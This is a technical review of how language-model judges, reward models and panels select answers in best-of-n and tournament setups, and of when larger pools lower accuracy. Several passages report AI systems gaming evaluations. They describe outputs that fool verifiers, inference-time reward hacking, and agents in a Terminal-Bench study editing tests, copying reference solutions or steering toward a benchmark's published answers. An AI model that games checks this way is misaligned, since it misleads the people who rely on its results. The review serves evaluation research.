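Repeated voting does harm if it raises the approval rate of wrong answers by a larger factor than that of correct ones. Suppose 30% of answers are correct and the judge approves each of them 95% of the time. For 60% of the wrong answers, its approval rate is 70%, and for the rest it is 10%. With one verdict per answer, 47% of approved answers are correct. With unlimited verdicts, the judge approves every correct answer and 60% of the wrong ones, so the share falls to 42%.

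Iyengar found that real language-model judges meet this condition on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, but not on GPQA. On MATH-500, a third of the wrong answers fooled at least six of eight judges.

Program tests can have the same weakness. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, had models write programs until one passed a short set of tests, then checked that program with a much longer set. Among programs that passed the short tests, those from weak models were more likely to be wrong than those from strong models. Several models were less accurate with unlimited attempts than GPT-4o was with one.

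In the same study, returning a working program counted as 1, returning a faulty one as −4 because of the harm it does, and returning none as 0. With these values, returning a program is worthwhile only if it has at least an 80% chance of working. The best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models shown. The models solved the easy tasks in their first few attempts, so later attempts went mostly to hard tasks, where a program that passed was more likely to be faulty.

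Net benefit declines here, but accuracy does not. The system stops at the first program that passes, so allowing more attempts never replaces a working program with a faulty one. It can only produce a program, working or faulty, where there would otherwise have been none. An ordinary tournament always returns an answer, so the choice that Stroebl and colleagues describe would arise only if the system could also decline to answer.

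### When the highest score wins

The highest-scoring answer can become less likely to be correct as the pool grows. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) trained a model to estimate the probability that a solution to a grade-school math problem was correct. The accuracy of the top-scoring solution improved up to 400 solutions per problem and then began to fall. Cobbe and colleagues suggested that a larger search eventually finds "adversarial solutions that fool the verifier". Gao and colleagues later studied the same rise and fall systematically with reward models.

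*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) explains when more samples help and when they hurt. The selected answer is correct only if the highest-scoring correct answer outscores the highest-scoring wrong one. With two answers, selection improves on a random choice if a correct answer outscores a wrong one more than half the time, but with many answers, the outcome depends almost entirely on which group has more answers with extremely high scores.

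Accuracy can therefore follow four patterns. It can rise steadily, fall steadily, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. If both groups' scores follow normal distributions, accuracy rises and then falls when correct answers have the higher average but wrong answers have the wider spread. The best wrong score catches up with the best correct one at a pool size of roughly

n* = exp((μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²))

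Here μ_c and μ_w are the average scores of correct and wrong answers, and σ_c and σ_w are their standard deviations. The formula gives only an order of magnitude, and accuracy does not peak exactly at n*.

The turning point is very sensitive to the spread. Suppose correct answers score 1 on average, with a standard deviation of 1, and wrong answers score 0 on average.

| Standard deviation of wrong answers' scores | Correct answer outscores a wrong one | Turning point n* |
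|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 71% | about 7 |
| 1.3 | 73% | about 260 |
| 1.1 | 75% | over 10²¹ |

These three scorers would get almost the same results in a test on random pairs, yet the first becomes harmful in quite small pools and the third never does in practice. Random-pair accuracy was also misleading in the earlier example with convincing wrong answers, where the judge was right on 74% of random mixed pairs but still chose worse winners in large knockouts. To find out whether a large pool is safe, a developer has to test the judge on the wrong answers it ranks highest.

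An average over many tasks can also hide declines on some of them. Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, had a robot-control model propose up to 75 short movement sequences at a time, and a simulator picked the one with the best predicted result. They deliberately made the simulator inaccurate in three ways. Over 60 simulated tasks, the share of attempts that finished the task safely rose from 43.8% with one proposal to 47.0% with 75. With an accurate simulator, it rose to 49.8%.

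On some groups of tasks, safe completion fell as the pool grew. On the hardest tasks near people, with a simulator that exaggerated the arm's response, it fell from 82% with 30 proposals to 70% with 75. The researchers picked out these cases because they showed the effect, and each rests on at most 50 attempts per pool size. More systematic evidence comes from actions that the simulator wrongly predicted to be safe. In one test, the researchers reused the same saved decisions and let the simulator choose among more of the proposals. The number of decisions with such an action rose from 95 with five proposals to 161 with 75.

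Selection can inflate a score even when people are the judges and nobody exploits their preferences. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that Meta privately tested 27 versions of its models on Chatbot Arena before releasing Llama 4. If 27 versions were equally good and each rating had a random error of about 10 points, the highest rating would overstate that version's quality by about 20 points. Here developers were selecting among models, not answers to one question. The inflated rating does not mean that the chosen model was worse than the others.

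### A test in which exploitation did not grow

The clearest counter-evidence comes from agents that select one action at a time. In *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents* (Bhandari, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), a model proposed several commands at each step of a computer task, and a stronger model read the list and picked one to run. The proposing models were K2-Horizon and Qwen3.6-35B, and the selectors were Kimi-K3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. The table combines the results for both selectors over four attempts at each of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1.

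| Writer and outcome | One command (no selection) | Four commands | Eight commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| K2-Horizon, passed | 73.3% | 77.9% | 76.7% |
| K2-Horizon, submitted wrong work | 20.2% | 19.5% | 20.9% |
| Qwen3.6-35B, passed | 47.5% | 52.8% | 55.2% |
| Qwen3.6-35B, submitted wrong work | 44.9% | 38.5% | 34.6% |

The researchers also had a model check all 2,300 passing attempts for cheating, such as editing the tests, copying the reference solution or downloading the benchmark's answers. It found 17 cases. Four were among the 430 passing attempts without selection, nine among the 931 with four commands, and four among the 939 with eight. In one case, the selector repeatedly chose commands that led the agent to the benchmark's published solution.

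This is good evidence that selection did not encourage cheating on the tests, but weaker evidence about whether wrong work fooled the selector, because the 2,300 attempts did not include any that convinced the selector and then failed the tests. The rates of wrong submissions are more relevant to that question. They fell steadily for Qwen3.6-35B and barely changed for K2-Horizon, which passed only nine fewer of its 712 attempts with eight commands than with four.

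The setting was also favorable because the selectors were more capable than the writers, the agent saw the result of each command before taking the next step, and the pool had only eight candidates. Bhandari and colleagues did not try a pairwise tournament, which they considered too expensive.

### Selecting less hard

The simplest way to prevent a growing pool from lowering accuracy is to cap its size. Cobbe and colleagues usually sampled 100 solutions because that captured most of the benefit with modest compute, and 100 was also well below the point where accuracy began to fall. A cap works with any selector, including a tournament, but the right size depends on the judge and the task.

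*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) proposes an algorithm, HedgeTune, for capping the pool size. It uses examples with both the selector's score and the true quality to find the pool size beyond which the winner's true quality falls. HedgeTune located this point for best-of-n. The method needs reliable quality labels, and a cap learned from one kind of question may be wrong for another.

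Yano and colleagues try to find the turning point without labels. They fit two overlapping normal distributions to the scores in a pool, assume that the higher one consists of correct answers, and stop sampling when the estimated turning point is near. Protection matters most when a group of convincing wrong answers has the highest scores, but in that case the method will treat them as correct.

A system can also keep the large pool but pick the winner partly at random. *Soft best-of-n* picks answer i with a probability proportional to exp(λr_i), where r_i is its score. When λ is zero, every answer is equally likely to win, and when λ is very large, the highest-scoring answer almost always wins. If three answers score 2, 1 and 0, a λ of 1 selects them 67%, 24% and 9% of the time, while a λ of 3 selects the first 95% of the time. An overrated answer can then lose even if it has the highest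 score, but the system also sometimes passes over answers that deserved their high scores.

Khattar and colleagues tested soft selection with 75 proposals per decision. The best setting raised safe completion from 48.7% to 53.0% when the simulator understated the arm's response, and from 47.8% to 52.2% when the simulator exaggerated it. With random errors in the predicted positions of objects, the gain was only about one percentage point. The best setting differed for each type of error, and they found these settings on the same tasks they used to report the results. A developer who had to choose a setting in advance might therefore gain less.

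Soft selection discounts all high scores alike. *Pessimism* specifically lowers the scores of unusual answers, on the theory that a reward model is least reliable on answers unlike its training data. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, trained a small network to predict a reward model's internal activations on ordinary answers to grade-school mathematics problems. The network predicts poorly when an answer is unusual, so they subtracted a multiple of its prediction error from the reward model's score. The table shows the best accuracy at any pool size, followed by the accuracy with 512 answers.

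| Problems | Reward model alone | Reward model with pessimism | Pessimism alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade-school mathematics) | 79.3%, then 71.5% | 82.6%, then 81.1% | 81.3%, then 80.3% |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 11.5%, then 8.5% | 12.3%, then 10.1% | 13.6%, then 11.9% |
| BIG-Bench Hard (varied reasoning) | 17.3%, then 1.7% | 18.5%, then 11.0% | 22.9%, then 22.1% |

Pessimism reduced the decline on all three sets, including two on which the network had not been trained. On those two, however, ignoring the reward model and choosing the most ordinary answer worked best. The reward model's scores were evidently making selection worse there, so the experiment may show less about how pessimism would work with a good scorer. Like majority voting, preferring ordinary answers can also fail on hard questions, where the correct answer may be the unusual one.

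HedgeTune, early stopping, soft selection and pessimism have been tried only with a separate numerical score for each answer. The closest test with a judge that compares answers used SCORPIO in recursive self-aggregation, where it kept the better half of the pool instead of a single winner.

A standard tournament can already select softly. If the judge follows the Bradley–Terry model, a match decided by one verdict is exactly soft best-of-n with two answers and a λ of 1, using the judge's hidden scores. Taking the majority of several verdicts has much the same effect as raising λ. This is why, in the earlier example with convincing wrong answers, large knockouts did much better with one verdict per match than with many. A developer who suspects a consistent bias could therefore use fewer verdicts per match, though this would cause more random errors when the judge is sound.

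## Rotating judges, panels of judges and votes by aspect

A single judge brings the same biases to every match of a tournament. One remedy is to spread the decisions over several judges, in the hope that they will not all favor the same wrong answer. *Rotation* assigns a different judge to each match or round. With a *panel*, several judges vote on every match. In *aspect voting*, one model votes several times on the same match, each time on a separate question, such as whether the facts are right or whether the logic holds.

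### Rotation averages the judges' biases

If the system rotates judges by drawing one at random for each match, the chance of a wrong verdict is the average of the judges' error rates. Suppose three judges prefer a certain kind of wrong answer to a correct one with probabilities 0.9, 0.3 and 0.3. With rotation, the wrong answer wins half of its matches against correct ones. With a majority vote, it wins with probability 0.468 if the judges err independently. This is the probability that the first judge and exactly one of the others vote for it (0.9 × 2 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.378) plus the probability that both of the others do (0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09).

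The table extends the example to a knockout among eight answers. Each answer has a 20% chance of being wrong in this way and is otherwise correct. In the last column, all three judges prefer the wrong answer 65% of the time.

| Who judges | Verdicts needed | Wrong answer wins, one judge biased | Wrong answer wins, all three biased |
|---|---|---|---|
| One random judge for the whole tournament | 7 | 27% | 37% |
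| A new random judge for each match | 7 | 20% | 37% |
| One judge per round, biased judge first | 7 | 17% | 37% |
| One judge per round, biased judge last | 7 | 15% | 37% |
| All three vote on each match | 21 | 17% | 46% |
| All three vote, each after five verdicts | 105 | 6% | 65% |

When only one of the three judges is biased, rotation keeps that judge from deciding every match a wrong answer plays. When all three share the bias, rotation has no effect and a panel makes the result worse. Repeated verdicts widen the difference because they strengthen each judge's leaning.

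When judges rotate by round, the last judge decides the final. If that judge is the biased one and a wrong answer meets a correct one in the final, the wrong answer wins 90% of the time. In this example, however, the two sound judges have usually eliminated the wrong answer by then, so the order of the judges makes little difference overall.

An expensive judge can also be worth using for the final alone. In the earlier example with convincing wrong answers, a knockout among 16 answers returned a correct one 57% of the time. If a stronger judge, which picks the correct answer over either kind of wrong one 80% of the time, decides only the final, the chance of a correct winner rises to 70%. Using the stronger judge for all 15 matches would raise it to 84%, so using it for the final alone gives almost half of the possible gain.

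No published experiment appears to have tested rotation inside a tournament. The closest evidence is from *CyclicJudge* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2026), which rotated judges over the questions of a benchmark. Five models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6, answered the 80 MT-Bench questions and scored all the answers, including their own. Three different models came first, depending on which of the five was judging. Qwen 2.5 7B tied for first when it was the judge, but came last when the scores of all five judges were averaged.

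Zhu and colleagues then simulated smaller evaluations, with five scores per question, and counted how often the top-ranked model differed from the full panel's top choice. This happened in 51% of simulations when one judge gave all the scores, 33% when they drew a judge at random for each answer, 27% when all five judges scored the same answer, and 20% when the judges took turns in a fixed cycle. The cycle had each judge score equally many answers, whereas random draws can by chance give one judge more than its share.

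These results only partly carry over to tournaments. Much of the difference between the judges was leniency. Llama 3.3 70B gave the five models average scores between 8.4 and 9.1, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave them between 6.0 and 8.7. Leniency doesn't matter in a match, because the same judge sees both answers. The benchmark also averages hundreds of scores, while one biased verdict in a knockout can eliminate a correct answer. Because the study measured success by agreement with the full panel, it could not detect a bias that all five judges share.

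A round-robin is a closer parallel because it sums each answer's results across matches. Eight answers can be compared in seven rounds of four matches, with each answer appearing once per round. If each of seven judges took one round, every judge would see every answer exactly once, without adding any verdicts.

A system can rotate the instructions instead of the judge. *AgentTune* (2026), a toolkit for training AI agents, includes a judge that receives a randomly chosen prompt at each call, so that the model in training cannot adapt to one fixed prompt. The paper describes this defense without giving test results. The reasoning applies less to an ordinary tournament, where the answers exist before any judge sees them, than to a system like OpenDeepThink, which rewrites its answers using the judge's criticisms.

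### How many independent votes a panel provides

The benefit of a panel depends on whether its members make different mistakes. If J judges have errors of equal variance and an average correlation of ρ between their errors, the effective number of judges is

J_eff = J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

J_eff equals J when the judges' errors are uncorrelated, and 1 when they are perfectly correlated, however many judges vote. For a correlation ρ between these extremes, J_eff cannot exceed 1/ρ. At a correlation of 0.4, three judges are equivalent to 1.7 independent ones, nine to 2.1, and an unlimited number to 2.5.

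In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured the correlation between the errors of nine judge models from seven families, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. In the main test, the judges read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The correct label was the one most common among 100 human annotators. The average correlation was 0.39, which makes the nine judges equivalent to 2.18 independent ones.

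The panel's majority was right on 72.0% of the pairs, while a majority of independent judges with the same individual error rates would have been right on about 94%. The best single judge scored 71.8%, and on two similar tasks the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. But a developer without labeled examples can't tell which judge is best, so the fairer comparison in that case is with an average judge. The nine judges' error rates average 32.5%, so drawing one at random for each item would be right on 67.5%. Voting was therefore 4.5 points more accurate than rotation, but it needed nine times as many judge calls.

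Kohli also tested the panel on 1,000 pairs from RewardBench, where the judges choose the better of two answers, as in a tournament match. The panel was right on 92.7% of pairs and the best single judge on 95.5%. A panel of independent judges would have reached 99.5%. The effective number of judges was 1.99.

Choosing judges from different companies made their errors only slightly less correlated. The average correlation was about 0.44 for two models from the same family and 0.39 for models from different families. The most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. Keeping only the best model from each of the seven families lowered the effective number from 2.18 to 1.93, because the better judges tended to fail on the same difficult items. Asking the judges to reason step by step lowered it to 1.94.

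When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with 36.9% for the majority when they disagreed. Independent judges who all agreed would have been wrong only about 0.02% of the time. Tournament designers could use split votes to choose which matches to check more closely, as long as they don't treat unanimity as proof.

Some of the apparent correlation may come from the labels. If the human majority is wrong about an item, nine correct judges will all seem to make the same mistake. On items where at least 80% of annotators agreed, the effective number was somewhat higher, at 2.67. RewardBench, where the better answer is less a matter of opinion, had one of the lowest effective numbers, so doubtful labels cannot explain most of the result.

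Larger panels add little. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, had 32 models label items from the same three collections and found an effective number between 1.97 and 2.23. When the goal was to reproduce the full spread of human opinion instead of one correct label, the same panels were worth 2.3 to 3.75 independent people. The lower range is more relevant to a tournament because it has to choose a winner.

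The same study suggests choosing members whose votes overlap less, even if they are less accurate individually. Li and colleagues started with panels of the five or seven most accurate judges and replaced at most two members. The models they removed ranked among the six most accurate, while those they added ranked between 15th and 32nd. Accuracy still rose by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points, because the removed models had largely duplicated other members' votes. In *SLMJury* (2026), which tested small models as judges, the best panel of three scored 89.61% and the best single judge 89.55%.

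### Which biases a panel can cancel

A panel is more useful when its members' biases are in opposite directions. In the tests of length and formatting described earlier, three of five judges preferred longer answers even when the extra length added no content, while all five preferred markdown. The table shows how often the favored version would win under rotation and under a majority vote. These figures assume that the judges are independent and that a coin toss breaks ties.

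| Favored version | One of the five judges, drawn at random | Majority of all five |
|---|---|---|
| Longer answer | 59% | 67% |
| Answer in markdown | 77% | 92% |

Rotation partly cancels the length preference because the judges disagree about it. Rotation and majority voting both leave a strong preference for markdown, and majority voting amplifies both biases because most of the judges share them. If the judges' errors were correlated, the vote would amplify these biases less, but it would also correct fewer random mistakes. Using a panel therefore doesn't remove the need to convert all answers to plain text.

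Panels can also average scores instead of counting votes. If three judges score an answer 7, 8 and 0, the average is 5, but the zero may only mean that the program could not read that judge's output. In *ROPOLL*, Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky (2026) found such failures in 33% of the smallest model's outputs on one set of multilingual prompts. They prove that a single judge with a large enough error can move the average by any amount, and they use the geometric median instead, which is the point with the smallest total distance to all the judges' scores. When each judge gives a single score, this is the ordinary median, which is 7 here. Tournaments that count votes already have this protection because each judge gets only one vote, but it works only while most of the panel is sound.

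### Why disagreement cannot reveal a shared error

Disagreement among judges may seem like a natural warning sign. But Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that it cannot reveal an error that all the judges share. They assume that each judge's score is an answer's true quality plus an error, and they divide the error into a part c that all judges share and a part u that differs from judge to judge. When the system averages J judges, the variance of the average's error is

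Var(c) + Var(u)/J

The expected disagreement between the judges, measured as the variance of their scores for one answer, is

((J − 1)/J) × Var(u)

The shared error c does not appear in the second formula, so judges can agree closely and all be wrong. They can also disagree a lot while their average is accurate, because their separate errors cancel.

Suppose three judges score one answer 8, 8 and 9 and another 6, 7 and 7. The first answer may be better by about 1.7 points, but it may be worse if all three judges overrate it by 3 points because of its confident tone. The scores are the same in both cases, so adding judges with the same weakness would not distinguish them. As with length bias, distinguishing them requires information from outside the panel, such as a test result or a trusted label.

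That outside information has to be reliable too. Afrin and Shihab show that if researchers measure the panel's errors against another model's scores, random errors in that model look exactly like an error shared by the whole panel. Two independent references can correct for this, but two related language models would probably not be independent enough.

The paper also gives a limit on how far selection can inflate the panel's score. If the system picks the highest average score among K candidates, the expected gap between the winner's score and its true quality is at most

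b + √(2v log K)

Here b is an error shared by every answer to the question, so it does not affect which one wins. The value v measures how much the average's error varies between answers. The bound requires that extreme errors be no more common than under a normal distribution with variance v. If the judges' errors are normal with equal variance σ², then v is σ²/J_eff.

The table gives this limit for judges whose errors have a standard deviation of one point, leaving out b.

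| Panel | 16 candidates | 256 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| One judge | 2.4 points | 3.3 points |
| Nine judges, correlation 0.39 | 1.6 points | 2.3 points |
| Nine independent judges | 0.8 points | 1.1 points |

The limit grows slowly with the number of candidates, but a panel of correlated judges reduces it much less than a panel of independent judges would. With a correlation of 0.39 between judges, nine judges choosing among 256 candidates have almost the same limit as one judge choosing among 16.

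This is an upper bound for averaged scores, not a prediction for tournaments. It would apply approximately to a tournament whose results follow the average of the judges' hidden scores. The gap can also grow without the winner's quality falling.

A panel helped in a small experiment by Afrin and Shihab, in which five scoring models chose among 32 solutions to each of 120 grade-school math problems. A very small language model wrote the solutions. Averaging all five models' scores raised the share of correct selections by 2.8 percentage points (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8) over using one of the models alone. It also inflated the winner's score less. More elaborate ways of combining the scores were not clearly better than a plain average. The panel chose a correct solution for only 10% of the problems, although 41% had one among the 32.

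### Discussion between judges and shared doubts

Judges can also discuss a match before deciding it. In *Judging with Many Minds*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested whether this makes them less biased. One model compared two answers, a second criticized its verdict, and the first could then revise the verdict. The researchers repeated the process after a change that should not affect the verdict, such as swapping the order of the answers or padding one of them, and measured how often the verdict stayed the same.

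Discussion made the verdicts of all four judge models less consistent. When DeepSeek-V3 judged MT-Bench answers alone, 82.1% of its verdicts stayed the same when the answers were swapped. This fell to 71.5% after one round of discussion with a second copy of itself, and did not recover after two more rounds. For padded answers, consistency fell from 74.6% to 68.7% after one round.

The debate's design may explain part of the decline. The prompt encouraged the critic to disagree, and a critic that opposes a sound verdict can make the judge abandon it. A longer exchange also adds randomness, which lowers consistency without favoring any feature. The results therefore show that this kind of debate is unstable, but not how much of the instability is bias. *SLMJury* measured accuracy instead, and every debate it tested scored 0.7 to 3.3 points below its strongest participant.

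The result changed when Ma and colleagues used a better critic, a model they had modified so that the order of the answers could not affect it. With this critic, GPT-4o-mini's consistency under swaps was 83.1% after three rounds, compared with 79.3% when it judged alone. They also tested a *meta-judge*, which reads independent verdicts from several models and then decides. It was about as consistent as a single judge, and slightly more consistent under swaps when it read more verdicts. A tournament that consults several judges should therefore probably collect their verdicts before any judge sees another's.

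Independent voting does not remove errors the judges share. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, found a clear example while training small models to answer short factual questions or say "I don't know". An accepted answer earned 1 point, "I don't know" half a point, and a rejected answer nothing. They made the judges strict so that the models would learn to abstain when unsure.

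The strict judges rejected many correct answers about the capitals of former states, such as the Roman Empire and Yugoslavia. The 750 training questions included twelve about such capitals that a model already answered correctly, and one judge rejected eleven of those answers. After training, the model was tested on new questions about former-state capitals, and it refused to answer 98% of those it had previously answered correctly. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", it still named most of these capitals correctly.

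A panel caused almost the same loss. Four judges from four developers mostly doubted the same answers. When one judge rejected a correct answer, at least two of the other three also rejected it in 76% to 88% of cases. A majority vote of five judges rejected ten or eleven of the twelve training answers, and the two models trained on its verdicts refused 85% and 95% of the former-state capitals they had known. Judges on a panel can also share the opposite error, as in the training experiment where a unanimous vote across three model families still accepted 55% of wrong answers.

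A tournament does not train the writer, so a shared doubt would not spread to new questions in this way, but it could still make certain kinds of correct answers lose their matches. Yue and Vance recommend counting a judge's rejections separately for each kind of question, because the overall accuracy and abstention rate did not reveal the lost category. The same check would be useful for a tournament's panel.

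### Votes on separate aspects

*Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments* (APT) varies the instructions instead of the judges. For mathematics problems, it uses five prompts. Three cover unit conversions, domain knowledge and unusual cases. The other two cover general correctness, with one asking the model to summarize the solutions first and the other asking it to look for mistakes. APT runs each prompt with the two answers in both orders, so a match takes ten calls, and a knockout among eight answers takes 70 calls over seven matches.

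To test whether the aspects matter, Guan and Du replaced the five prompts with a generic question, "which solution is better?", asked five times per match. On 150 problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, voting by aspect selected a correct answer from GPT-5.2's pools 82.67% of the time, while repeating the generic question did so 69.33% of the time, a difference of 20 problems. Asking the generic question only once gave 66.67%, so the four extra votes added less than three points.

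The table compares both versions with majority voting and with a method that judges each answer separately with the five aspect prompts and counts approvals. All methods chose among eight answers. GPT-5-mini judged GPT-5.2's answers, and Gemini 2.5 Flash judged Gemini 3.1 Pro's.

| Writer and problems | Majority voting | Five aspects, each answer alone | Five generic comparisons | Five aspect comparisons |
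|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, Invitational Examination | 66.0% | 78.0% | 69.3% | 82.7% |
| GPT-5.2, Harvard-MIT Tournament | 26.9% | 36.6% | 31.2% | 39.8% |
| GPT-5.2, Humanity's Last Exam | 12.0% | 12.7% | 11.0% | 15.0% |
| GPT-5.2, legal chess moves | 52.7% | 62.0% | 61.7% | 70.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Invitational Examination | 96.7% | 96.7% | 95.3% | 98.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Harvard-MIT Tournament | 50.5% | 50.5% | 49.5% | 54.8% |
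| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Humanity's Last Exam | 48.0% | 46.3% | 43.3% | 49.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, legal chess moves | 99.0% | 97.3% | 96.7% | 98.7% |

Comparing answers was not enough on its own. In all eight rows, the tournament with the generic question did worse than judging each answer alone by aspect, though some of the differences are tiny. With Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers, this tournament also did worse than majority voting in every row. The aspect tournament was the best method in seven of the eight rows.

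Guan and Du attribute the gain to the variety of criteria, and argue that votes on different aspects are less likely to repeat the same error. As evidence, they report that accuracy rose as they used more of the five prompts. But the aspect prompts also give better instructions than the generic question, since some tell the judge to look for mistakes or work step by step. The experiment does not separate these explanations. Running the best aspect prompt five times would show how much of the gain depends on variety.

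Separate votes also limit how much weight the judge can give to style. Cao and colleagues found that judges differ in how they weight each attribute, but in APT the developer sets those weights by choosing the prompts. A prompt about clarity would let style affect one vote, but the prompts in this study concern correctness. Separate votes cannot correct a factual error that the model has learned, since every vote may repeat it.

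In these tests, accuracy did not fall as pools grew to 16 answers, the largest size tested. From eight to 16 answers, accuracy on the Harvard-MIT problems rose from 39.8% to 41.9% for GPT-5.2 and from 54.8% to 59.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. On Humanity's Last Exam, Gemini 3.1 Pro's tournament reached 52.0% with 16 answers but still failed to select an available correct answer on 13.7% of the questions. These results don't rule out a decline in larger pools, because accuracy in the earlier example with convincing wrong answers was also still rising at 16.

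The draw had a modest effect on overall accuracy. With five random brackets per problem, GPT-5.2's results ranged from 80.7% to 84.0% on the Invitational Examination and from 36.6% to 40.9% on the Harvard-MIT problems. Brackets with similar overall accuracy can still pick different winners on individual problems. Guan and Du attribute the stability to the fact that most problems had several correct answers in the pool, so one could be eliminated and another could still win. If only one answer in the pool were correct, the result would depend more on the draw.

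Each aspect's preferences were also mostly free of cycles, with 89% to 98% of three-answer groups being transitive, depending on the aspect and the judge. But the combined votes can form a cycle even when every aspect ranks the answers consistently. Suppose one aspect ranks three answers A, B, C, another B, C, A, and a third C, A, B. A then beats B by two votes to one, B beats C, and C beats A. Checking each aspect separately would miss this cycle, so a developer should also check the combined votes.

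No experiment has tested whether aspect votes would work better with judges from several model families. In the main experiments, the judge came from the same family as the writer, except when GPT-5-mini judged answers from the small model Qwen3-8B. In that case, the aspect tournament reached 31.3% on the Invitational Examination, compared with 21.3% for majority voting. When GPT-5-mini judged its own answers, the aspect tournament reached 64.7%, compared with 53.3%. Neither test compared different judges on the same answers.

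A direct test would compare three versions on the same pools with the same number of calls: one model voting on five aspects, five models each answering the generic question, and five models each voting on a different aspect. Kohli's results suggest that choosing models from different companies would not by itself add much independence. The models would have to make different mistakes on the pairs that decide the tournament, and measuring that requires examples with known correct answers.
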